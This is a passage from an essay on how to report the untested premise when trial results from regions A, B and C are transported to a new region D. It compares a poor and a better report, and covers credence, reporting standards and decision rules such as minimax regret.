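An abstract can also omit conditions that the paper states. The abstract of *Beyond Reweighting* ends by suggesting a new approach to distribution shift and external validity in general, but in the introduction Jin and colleagues limit their interpretation to settings like the replication projects, where nobody deliberately recruits a different kind of participant. The abstract does mention that the evidence comes from replication projects, so a careful reader might guess the limit. In their abstract, Asiaee and colleagues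 claim that their bounds have the right coverage "when the true outcome shift falls within the specified Λ", which states the condition in the same sentence as the claim and adds only ten words.

Sometimes a journalist never receives the assumptions behind an estimate. In July 2010 *The New York Times* reported on its front page that an outstanding kindergarten teacher was worth about $320,000 a year, the present value of the extra money a class of pupils could expect to earn over their careers. The columnist also recommended higher pay for the best teachers. The research was public only as slides from a conference talk, which gave too little detail about the data and assumptions for anyone to assess the figure. Manski blames the newspaper for overreach, but even a more cautious journalist could not have reported conditions that were missing from the slides.

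Manski chose his cases to illustrate a classification of bad practices. They show that conditions get lost, sometimes in prominent places, but not how often this happens or at which stage most are lost.

### Two reports on region D

The trials in A, B and C can illustrate the difference between a poor report and a good one. Suppose that each trial had 185 older and 185 younger people in each arm, and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95 per cent interval for the average gain in D then runs from 7.4 to 9.4 points, if the premise about D is true. A poor report might read as follows:

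> The programme will raise test scores in region D by 8.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.4 to 9.4). Trials in three regions gave consistent results. As with any study, the findings may not apply in all settings.

A better one is longer:

> If people in D would gain as much from the programme as people of the same age gained in A, B and C, it would raise the average score there by 8.4 points. The 95 per cent interval, which allows only for sampling error, is 7.4 to 9.4. Nobody can test this condition yet because the programme has not been tried in D. Older people's gains did not differ significantly between any two of A, B and C, and each comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points. There is some reason to expect similar gains in D, because regular attendance accounted for most of the benefit in the trials, and registers from other evening classes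 suggest that older people in D would attend about as regularly. It is unknown whether they would learn as much when they attended. If younger people gain 2 points, the programme is worth its cost as long as older people gain more than 5.75 points, which is 4.25 fewer than in the trials. A pilot in D with 100 older people in each arm would provide strong evidence against the condition if older people gained less than about 7 points.

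Every calculation in the poor report is correct, but its caveat would fit any study, so the authorities cannot tell which feature of D to worry about. The better report puts the premise in the same sentence as the 8.4 because people who quote a report usually copy a single sentence. If the premise comes two paragraphs later or in an appendix, people will quote the figure without it.

"Consistent results" is the most misleading phrase in the poor report. Manski lists a similar mistake among his types of certitude, treating failure to reject a hypothesis as proof of it. With these sample sizes, each comparison would miss a 4-point difference between two sources about one time in five. A shortfall in D only slightly larger than 4 points would reverse the decision. A reader can notice this only if the report gives the power of the comparisons along with their results.

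The report also has to give positive grounds for the premise. Where nobody has looked for evidence, writing "there is no evidence that D is different" only shifts the burden of proof. Manski finds an example in Milton Friedman's 1950s case for school vouchers. Friedman answered the argument that private schools would increase class divisions by saying this was "not at all clear", and cited no evidence either way. Someone who preferred public schools could have given him the same reply. An opponent of the programme in D could likewise say that there is no evidence that D is the same, and the discussion would end there. The attendance registers are evidence that both sides can check.

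How far the premise must fail before it matters depends on the decision. Asiaee and colleagues propose reporting the smallest value of Λ at which the bounds include an effect of zero. In the earlier example that value is 2, but the programme may stop being worth its cost once Λ reaches about 1.37. Reporting only the first value would make the recommendation look more robust than it is.

The threshold for refuting the premise is different. If older people in the pilot gained 6.5 points, the difference from the trials would be too large to attribute to chance, and the authorities should stop believing that D responds as the other regions do. They might still adopt the programme, because their best estimate of the average gain would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6.5 = 5.6 points. Naming both thresholds in advance also makes it harder for the analyst to explain away an awkward result.

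When several premises are plausible, a report should give the conclusion under each one. Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin did this in a 1998 study of whether confining young offenders in Utah led to more or less reoffending than other sentences. Nobody knew how judges had chosen the sentences, and without an assumption about that, the data supported only weak conclusions. If judges chose whichever sentence made reoffending less likely, the results suggested that confining everyone would increase crime. If judges confined the offenders they considered most dangerous, the results suggested the opposite. Had two research teams each published only one of these findings, they could have mistaken a disagreement about judges for a disagreement about the data.

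A headline has no room for all this. If only one sentence can be kept, it could be "The programme would pay for itself in D if older people there gained at least 5.75 points; in the trials they gained 10." An editor who cuts half of that sentence will notice that something is missing.

### The probability that the interval is right

Readers may still want a single measure of how far to trust the interval from 7.4 to 9.4. Suppose it has 95 per cent coverage if the premise holds, meaning that the method produces an interval containing the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples. Suppose also that the analyst gives the premise a probability, or credence, of 0.7. Then her overall probability that the method will produce an interval containing the true value is

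0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × *c*

where *c* is the coverage if the premise fails. Nothing in the guarantee restricts *c*, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall probability therefore lies between 0.665 and 0.965.

| Credence in the premise | Lowest overall probability | Highest overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.955 |
| 0.7 | 0.665 | 0.965 |
| 0.4 | 0.380 | 0.980 |

The highest value rises as credence falls because, when the premise fails, an interval could in principle always contain the true value, which would be better than 95 per cent. The last column therefore should not reassure anyone who doubts the premise.

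The analyst can say more about *c* by describing how the premise might fail. If older people in D would gain 4 points, the true average is 3.6, and an interval centred near 8.4 will almost never contain it, so the overall probability is about 0.665. If older people would gain 9.5 points, the true average is 8.0, and the interval will contain it about 87 per cent of the time, which raises the overall probability to 0.93.

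A larger trial can lower the overall probability. With 25 times as many participants, it would fall from 0.93 to 0.67, because the interval would be a fifth as wide and, in the case where the true average is 8.0, would contain that value only about 2 per cent of the time. Using a 99 per cent interval raises the lowest overall probability only from 0.665 to 0.693, and no interval that allows only for sampling error can raise it above 0.7. To raise it further, the analyst needs a premise that she finds more credible.

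### Whether to publish the analyst's credence

To decide by expected value, the authorities need to judge how probable the premise is. If the programme would gain 10 points when the premise held and lose 4 when it failed, it was worth adopting if the premise had a probability above 0.29, or above 0.55 if losses mattered three times as much as gains. An analyst who has spent a year on the trials can probably judge this better than the officials who read her report, so it would be odd for her to withhold her opinion.

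The 0.95 is a property of a method, and anyone can check it by simulating many trials in which the premise is true and counting how often the interval contains the right answer. The 0.7 is one person's judgement about D and does not come from the trials. If she multiplies the two and publishes "67 per cent confidence", a reader who trusts her statistics but not her knowledge of D cannot tell which part of the figure to reject.

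An analyst can describe δ, adherence in D relative to the trials, with a probability distribution, then draw many values from it and summarize the resulting estimates, as Ross and colleagues suggest. The choice of distribution can affect the conclusion. In the earlier example, the average gain in D is 2 + 6.4δ, and the programme is worth its cost when δ is above 0.47. One official thinks all values of δ from 0.4 to 1 are equally probable, and another thinks this of all values from 0.2 to 0.8.

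| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Range for δ | 0.4 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Average gain in D | 4.6 to 8.4 points | 3.3 to 7.1 points |
| Probability that the programme is worth its cost | 89% | 55% |

Both columns are based on the same trials. The 89 per cent looks like a statistical result, so a report that gave only that figure would hide the disagreement about evening classes.

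It seems best to publish the credence on a separate line from the conditional result, with the name of the person who holds it and her reasons. The conditional result should be complete without the credence, so that readers can substitute their own. The credence should also be in a claim that could plausibly be true. Two regions are never exactly alike, so a probability of 0.7 that older people in D would gain exactly as much as elsewhere makes little sense if taken literally. The probability that they would gain more than 5.75 points is easier to think about and directly relevant to the decision.

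### What existing standards require

Several professions have rules for reporting untestable assumptions, but none of the four compared here was written for results like the 8.4.

Regulators who assess drug trials ask companies to state the key assumptions of an analysis, describe precisely the effect they want to estimate, and plan a sensitivity analysis in advance. They mention tipping points as one way to present the sensitivity analysis. They also recommend a structured approach, because if an analyst changes several assumptions at once, nobody can tell which change mattered, and they add that it may be useful to distinguish testable assumptions from untestable ones. If a company cannot thoroughly explore the consequences of a doubtful assumption, the regulators may refuse to base a decision on that analysis. Companies must also disclose which analyses they planned and which they added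 after seeing the data. A report on D should likewise disclose whether the analyst chose the range of shortfalls before or after seeing the results, since an analyst who has seen them can easily choose a range that stops just short of 4.25.

The sensitivity analysis chapter of the National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) mainly asserts that researchers should carry out some form of sensitivity analysis. It leaves the form fairly open because the methods were still developing. Scharfstein, Hogan and Herman (2012) adapted the advice for orthopaedic trials in *On the Prevention and Analysis of Missing Data in Randomized Clinical Trials*. The National Research Council prefers preventing missing data to correcting for them afterwards, and in D prevention would mean a pilot.

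The 2025 TARGET statement is a 21-item reporting checklist for observational studies that imitate a randomized trial. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues developed it from a review of published studies, a survey of experts and a three-day meeting, then tested it with 108 potential users (*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*). Researchers have to summarize their key assumptions in the abstract, where conditions are often left out. They also have to describe and justify the assumptions in the methods section, report how sensitive the results are to them, interpret the findings under them, and discuss whether they are plausible.

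Cashin and colleagues also advise against the phrase "emulated trial" because a reader might think that the researchers had randomized participants. Similar care would help in naming transported results. "The effect predicted for D from trials elsewhere" is clearer than "the effect in D", which sounds like a measurement.

Engineers often present the argument that a system is safe as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim appears in a box, with lines to the narrower claims and evidence that support it. An oval marked A contains an assumption, which the engineer states without support. In a diagram for D, the claim that the programme is worth its cost would be at the top, and the premise about older people would be in an oval attached to it. The oval's position shows which claims would lose support if the premise were false, which a list of limitations at the end of a paper seldom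 does. But an engineer can also put her most doubtful premise in an oval and never try to support it. It would be better to draw the premise about D as a claim, connect the attendance registers to it as evidence, and mark the part about learning as unsupported.

| Standard | What it covers | What a report on D would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Drug regulators' guidance | Effects in the trial population or part of it | An assumption about people outside the trial |
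| National Research Council | Missing outcomes among trial participants | The same treatment for people who were never in a trial |
| TARGET | Effects in the population that the eligibility criteria define | An item on transfer to a different population |
| Goal Structuring Notation | Any assumption in a safety argument | The size of failure that matters and the observation that would refute the premise |

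TARGET has a narrow gap that matters for transported results. A study's eligibility criteria define the population to which its results apply, so the study can satisfy all 21 items without discussing any other population. TARGET's examples of assumptions to report in the abstract are the absence of unmeasured confounding and problems such as measurement error and missing data. The gap reflects scope rather than oversight, since Issa Dahabreh, a co-author, helped develop bias functions for transported results. Cashin and colleagues expect extensions of the checklist, and one for transported results could reuse most of its items. It would have to add three: which population the conclusion is about, which mechanisms that population is supposed to share with the sources, and what evidence from that population would show that it does not share them.

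### Acting on a conditional report

Officials may complain that they can't act on a report full of conditions. Manski tells a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. Johnson is said to have replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The econometrician Jerry Hausman similarly told Manski that "the client needs a point" when Manski presented his early work on bounds in 1988.

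Manski answers that most people make sensible probabilistic predictions when researchers ask them to, and that policy makers are presumably no less capable. In a later paper, he finds only weak evidence that the public cannot cope with uncertainty. Some people tolerate some kinds of uncertainty badly, but people differ a great deal. This evidence bears only indirectly on a report like the one for D, because someone who can state a probability may still overlook the condition when reading someone else's sentence. Manski concedes that the available data cannot refute the claim that false certainty serves policy makers better, though he does not find it credible. The claim that the client needs a point estimate therefore also rests on an untested premise.

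A client who needs a number can have the break-even gain of 5.75 points, which does not depend on how older people in D would respond.

A better argument for official point estimates is that they help people coordinate. If every party in a budget negotiation uses the CBO's figure, they can argue about policy without first arguing about forecasts. Manski suggests that the CBO could keep this advantage by publishing a low and a high figure and adopting a convention for picking a point between them when the rules require one. He worries that the present arrangement will break down once people stop taking the figures at face value. The authorities of D could likewise enter 8.4 in their budget, provided the document also stated the condition and the break-even gain.

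Decision theory offers several ways to choose without deciding how likely the premise is to be true. The easiest case is when an option is worse than some alternative whatever the truth about D. If a rival programme at the same cost would certainly raise the average score by 9 points, D should choose it without needing to settle the premise, because 9 is more than both 8.4 and 3.6.

When no option is best in every case, the recommendation depends on the decision rule. Suppose again that the programme brings a net benefit of 3.4 points if the premise holds and a net loss of 1.4 if it fails. Under the maximin rule, D should pick the option with the best worst case, which is to reject the programme, since the worst result of rejecting it is no change. Under the minimax-regret rule, D should pick the option whose result could fall least short of what would have been best in hindsight. Adopting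 the programme could fall short by at most 1.4 points and rejecting it by up to 3.4, so D should adopt it. Manski says that there is no single right rule. The choice depends on how much the authorities fear a loss compared with a missed benefit, and they should make that judgement rather than the analyst.

They may not have to choose between everything and nothing. If they introduce the programme for a share *f* of the population, the regret is 1.4*f* if the premise fails and 3.4(1 − *f*) if it holds. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at

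*f* = 3.4 / (1.4 + 3.4) ≈ 0.71

At that share, D is on average at most about 1 point worse off than with perfect foresight. If losses matter three times as much, the best share falls to about 0.45. The calculation assumes that costs and benefits grow in proportion to the number of people served, which may not be true of a programme with high fixed costs. But if a lottery decides which districts begin first, the authorities can compare older people's scores in those districts with scores in the others, which will give them the outcomes from D that the original report lacked.
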